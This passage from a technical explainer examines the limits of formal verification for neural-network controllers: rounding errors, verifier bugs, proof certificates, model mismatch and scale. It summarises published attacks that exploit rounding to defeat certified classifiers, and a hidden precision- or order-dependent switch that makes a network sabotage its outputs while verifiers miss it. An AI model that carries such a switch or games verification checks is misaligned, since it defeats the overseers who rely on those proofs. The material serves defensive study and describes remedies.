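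The written specification usually gives the start states, horizon and property. The guarantee also depends on conditions that are easier to overlook: the deployed program has to compute what the verifier analyzed, the verifier's analysis has to be correct, and the model has to match the physical system.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most network verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 1 in 64-bit floating point but 0 in the common 32-bit format, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

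Rounding can invalidate a safety proof even for the one-unit controller f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.9). Suppose outputs above 0.05 are unsafe. In real arithmetic, every input of 0.95 or less is then safe. But 32-bit floating point stores 0.95 as roughly 0.949999988 and 0.9 as roughly 0.899999976, so the output is about 0.050000012, which is above the limit. A verifier that used the stored constants would detect this error, but it could still miss rounding inside a longer calculation. If the limit were 0.0501, the output would still be safe despite the error.

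Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such errors in image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to certify that no small change to an image would change its classification. Their attack had three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to another class.
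3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that bring the image closer still, until the deployed network misclassifies it.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases (32 images from each of two datasets, each tried on five implementations of the network's calculations). One implementation, a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of those successes in its 64 cases. Switching to a faster software library after verification can therefore invalidate a proof, even if the weights don't change.

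The darkened images were chosen to lie at the edge of what the verifier could certify. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images. Neither result shows how often rounding matters for a controller.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) provide more relevant evidence in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. They translated verified networks, including controllers, into C programs that use 32-bit arithmetic. For 206 of 208 unsafe problems, they reproduced a violation that a real-number verifier had found. This suggests that rounding seldom changes the verdict for ordinary networks, but they had no equivalent check for the "safe" verdicts and had to trust the original verifiers.

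### Networks with a hidden switch

An attacker can greatly increase the effect of rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added a hidden switch to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. One unit performs a calculation like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 or 1 depending on the precision. The result determines whether the network gives normal answers or deliberately wrong ones. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

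Other switches respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers. One network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, on the same graphics processor with the same software.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of three order switches, six missed the second-hardest, and none missed the easiest. The hardest order switch never activated in the eight environments they tried, so it is a possible failure that nobody has observed in use.

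Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a switch. The attack mainly matters to buyers who verify a network from a supplier they don't trust.

One remedy is to keep the precision, rounding and order of operations constant in the deployed program and have the verifier use exactly the same ones. Szász and colleagues explain that the verifier's bounds then cover the deployed network too. This requires the deployed program to run deterministically, and programs on parallel hardware often do not.

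Another remedy is *quantization*, which restricts a network to a coarse grid of numbers. If every weight is a multiple of s₁ and every input to a layer is a multiple of s₀, the exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If rounding errors never exceed E and s₀s₁ is greater than 2E, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact value. Jia and Rinard suggest this as a way to make the verifier and the deployed network agree.

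A proof about a network does not cover a version quantized afterward, because quantizing changes the weights. The developer has to verify the quantized network itself, with a tool that supports quantized networks. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* notes that verifiers for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantized ones.

### Verifying the deployed code

Software verifiers can analyze the program itself, including its rounding. They can catch, for example, a rounding error in SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use instead of ReLU. SoftSign always rises with x in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999.

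Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 neural-network programs with known answers, allowing 15 minutes for each. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the programs and wrong ones on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. The table shows the four tools with the most correct verdicts.

| Tool | Correct | Safe program called unsafe | Unsafe program called safe |
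| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |

PeSCo's ten errors are the most dangerous kind, because they would let an unsafe program pass.

The programs included 296 problems about learned controllers for CartPole, formation flight and spacecraft docking. The controllers had two layers of 64 to 256 units. CBMC solved 80 of the problems (27%) and the other seven tools solved none, so the reported average of 3% understates what the best tool can do.

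ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 problems but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114. For now, a developer can use these tools to check individual layers and small networks, but usually not a whole controller.

### Wrong verdicts from verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, awards a tool 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. A wrong "safe" verdict can therefore go unnoticed if no tool finds such an input.

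The table gives main-track results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The error counts also include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Verdicts counted as correct | Errors, strict check | Errors, tolerant check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
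| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

The tolerant check accepts a counterexample even if the output falls short of a violation by up to a millionth. The organizers added it after they found inputs that broke a rule on one machine but not on another. All the additional errors were "safe" verdicts.

Those verdicts may be correct, since a rule can hold by less than a millionth. But they leave almost no room for rounding error, so a certifier should not rely on them for a different machine. SobolBox's many errors are less surprising, because its "safe" verdicts are not proofs.

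A verifier with a clean competition record can still have bugs. *SoundnessBench* (2024), the set of planted failures mentioned earlier, exposed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. It originally had 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks trained to behave correctly on most other inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 version that adds a network with connections that skip layers.

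In the 2025 version, every problem had a planted failure, so a tool that always answered "unsafe" would have passed. Another benchmark in the same competition tests for both wrong "safe" answers and wrong "unsafe" answers. It turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, into networks.

Running a second verifier is a useful check, but agreement between the two is limited evidence because both may make the same mistake. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools increasingly use the same approach, which combines linear bounds with splitting.

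Tools can also interpret the same network file differently. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, has no formal definition. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence with no formula. A working group is now developing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

### Proofs that a second program can check

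Unlike a counterexample, an ordinary "safe" verdict gives users nothing to check, so they have to trust the verifier. A *proof certificate* records the steps of the verifier's proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check.

Suppose a verifier claims that the one-unit controller's output y stays below 0.05 for every x up to 0.94. The certificate divides the proof into two cases:

- If the unit is inactive, y = 0. A violation would need y ≥ 0.05, which is impossible.
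- If the unit is active, y = x − 0.9. Since x ≤ 0.94, y is at most 0.04, which also rules out a violation.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that neither allows a violation. For a larger network, a case may involve thousands of inequalities. The certificate then lists a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding these multipliers is hard, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which the checker can do with exact fractions.

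The certificate can be very large because a verifier may split a problem into millions of cases. VNN-COMP 2025 did not require certificates, although Kaulen and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal.

A valid certificate rules out a bug in the verifier's reasoning. It doesn't help if the deployed network rounds differently, the property is wrong, or the model doesn't match the physical system.

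### When the physical system differs from the model

The cruise controller that brakes at a gap of 50 meters has 10 meters to spare when the closing speed is 20 m/s and full braking slows the car by 5 m/s every second. It can tolerate some error in the sensor, the timing or the brakes, but not necessarily in all three at once.

| Difference from the model | Gap when the car starts to slow | Gap needed | Result |
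| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 m | 40 m | safe |
| Sensor overestimates the gap by 4 m | 46 m | 40 m | safe |
| Brakes respond 0.2 seconds late | 46 m | 40 m | safe |
| Brakes manage only 4.5 m/s² | 50 m | 44.4 m | safe |
| All three | 42 m | 44.4 m | crash |

Three separate proofs, each allowing for one of these differences, would all succeed, yet the car could still crash. A single proof has to allow for all the differences that can occur together.

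Current methods can account for bounded differences between the model and the real system. To cover changes in the dynamics, a verifier can, for example, let the braking strength take any value within a range. To cover a delay, it can add the commands that have not yet taken effect to the state. A ten-step delay in one steering command adds ten state variables, which can make the problem too large for methods that use a grid.

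To account for sensor error, Lin and colleagues combine the sensor, the state estimator and the controller into one function, and assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus a bounded error. They argue that this loses no generality, because a large enough bound covers any error that occurs in use. But nobody knows in advance how large that bound must be, and a very large one would leave few states that the method can prove safe.

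Cameras are harder to include, because no simple formula gives the image for each position. One approach is to train a second network to generate the images. A VNN-COMP benchmark for a taxiing aircraft joins such a generator to the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof then covers only the images the generator can produce, so it does not cover glare, dirt or runway markings that are absent from those images.

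Another approach is to bound the pixels directly, but the resulting proof often covers only a very small range of camera motion. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. A proof over such a small range does not guarantee anything about what the robot will do after it has driven a meter.

### Proofs about a simplified system

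To make a proof possible, developers often replace the controller or the dynamics with something simpler. The proof applies to the original only if someone bounds the difference between the original and its replacement.

Suppose the simplified system is the earlier example, in which every step halves the state x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the simplified system's next state is at most 0.5 in size. If the original system's next state differs from that by at most δ, it is at most 0.5 + δ in size, so the proof also holds for the original system when δ is no more than 0.5. If δ is 0.6, the next state could be 1.1, and the proof fails. If nobody has bounded δ, the proof applies only to the simplified system.

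The linear formulas in ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues' method, described earlier, come with such a bound. In a VNN-COMP benchmark based on the method, verifiers must confirm that the network's output stays within that bound.

Another VNN-COMP benchmark concerns the stability of a two-dimensional quadrotor. It replaces the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers only have to handle ReLU units. A proof on this benchmark applies to the approximation, and drawing conclusions about the quadrotor would also require a bound on the approximation's error.

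A developer can also deploy the simplified version itself, as with the rounded inputs in the ACAS Xu study. Similarly, a proof about a tree that imitates a network holds if the tree controls the machine.

### How large a system can be

The largest networks in verification papers usually appear in proofs of *local robustness*, which show that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's decision. These proofs do not cover the whole range of inputs that a controller may receive.

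| Claim | Example | Network size | Inputs or state variables | Horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local robustness, attempted | VGG16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | One decision |
| Local robustness, proved | CIFAR-100 image classifier | Up to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | One decision |
| Single decisions over a wide range, proved | ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 5 | One decision |
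| Safety certificate over a bounded state space, attempted | cersyve control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | One step that repeats |
| Closed-loop safety, proved | ARCH-COMP | Up to about 1,000 units | 2 to 12 | 10 to 500 decisions |

"Attempted" means that the competition included the problem, not that any tool solved it. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel can change.

Memory limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. They divided the weights of wide networks between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39% without changing the bounds. They also completed the CIFAR-100 proof this way. Dividing the weights helps less when the verifier has to split the problem into cases, because the slopes it optimizes for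 each unit then take up more memory than the weights.

A local robustness proof covers a tiny part of the input space. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, each of an image's 3,072 values can change by at most 1/255 of its full range. These images fill at most (2/255)^3072 of the space of all possible images, or about 10^−6468. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the fraction understates how much a proof covers of what a camera might record, but no realistic number of such proofs could cover all of it.

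A controller can also be robust without being safe. A cruise controller that never brakes is perfectly robust, because sensor noise never changes its action. Marzari and colleagues add that a controller can be locally robust at every step and still fail over a long run as small errors build up.

Proofs that cover a whole state space are still limited to few dimensions and small networks. The cersyve benchmark combines the controller, the dynamics and the certificate in a single network, and the verifier must determine whether the certificate's conditions hold everywhere within a bounded state space. Proving this comes much closer to the guarantee needed for a controller than proving the robustness of a large image classifier does.

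### Formal proofs as evidence for approval

Aviation companies are interested in formal proofs because they need approval from regulators. In its description of a VNN-COMP benchmark, the manufacturer Collins Aerospace says that safety-critical aircraft functions need "high-assurance design and verification methods" to be approved. It considers checking a trained network's correctness and robustness crucial for showing that the network has no unintended functions. In 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a report on formal methods for learned components, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*.

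The benchmark shows what such evidence might look like. Its networks estimate how long an aircraft component will last, using sensor data from recent flights. The rules are of three kinds:

- Robustness: the estimate must not change much if a few sensor values shift by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the expected direction when an input rises or falls.
- Range: if the inputs lie within given limits, the estimate must too.

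The first two kinds apply only around individual test examples. The networks also advise on maintenance rather than steer the aircraft, so they don't need a closed-loop proof. Approval of such a component would therefore be weak evidence that a regulator would accept similar proofs for a learned flight controller. A controller's developer would also have to justify the model of the aircraft, the range of conditions and the software that runs the network.

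### Judging a published claim

Lin and colleagues' proof for a taxiing aircraft is a good test case because they state their assumptions openly. As in Chakraborty and Bansal's runway study, a simple formula steers the aircraft using a network's estimates of its position and heading. They claim that the aircraft stays on the runway despite errors in these estimates.

| Question | Answer for the taxiing aircraft |
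| --- | --- |
| Which controller does the proof cover? | The steering formula. The proof replaces the image network with limits on its errors. |
| From which starts? | The test starts on the centerline, facing straight ahead. The method also computes which other starts are safe. |
| For how long? | 20 seconds, or 100 meters at the assumed speed. |
| What must never happen? | The aircraft leaves the runway. Reaching a destination is not part of the rule. |
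| Which dynamics? | A constant 5 m/s and immediate turning, with no wind, skidding or steering delay in the equations. |
| Which sensor errors? | Any error within fixed limits, which cover 99.68% of the errors on a set of test images. |
| Does the arithmetic match? | Largely, for the image network, if the test images ran on the deployed software. The steering formula needs a separate check. |
| Can others check the result? | The code is public, but the value function comes from a grid and is approximate between its points. |

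The sensor errors are the main weakness. If 0.32% of images produce errors outside the limits and these errors are independent, a run with 100 images has about a 27% chance of including at least one. The proof does not apply to a run with such an error, although the aircraft may well recover from a single bad estimate.

Errors from consecutive images are probably not independent. For example, the runway marking that misled the network in Chakraborty and Bansal's study could stay in view for many images. Errors outside the limits may therefore come in long runs, which are much harder to recover from than isolated errors.

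This result shows that the steering formula tolerates estimation errors up to a stated size for 20 seconds. Before using it on a real aircraft, a developer would need to measure the errors on the intended runways, in different weather and at different times of day. The developer would also need to add wind and steering delay to the model and repeat the proof, then make the aircraft stop safely if its estimates become unreliable.
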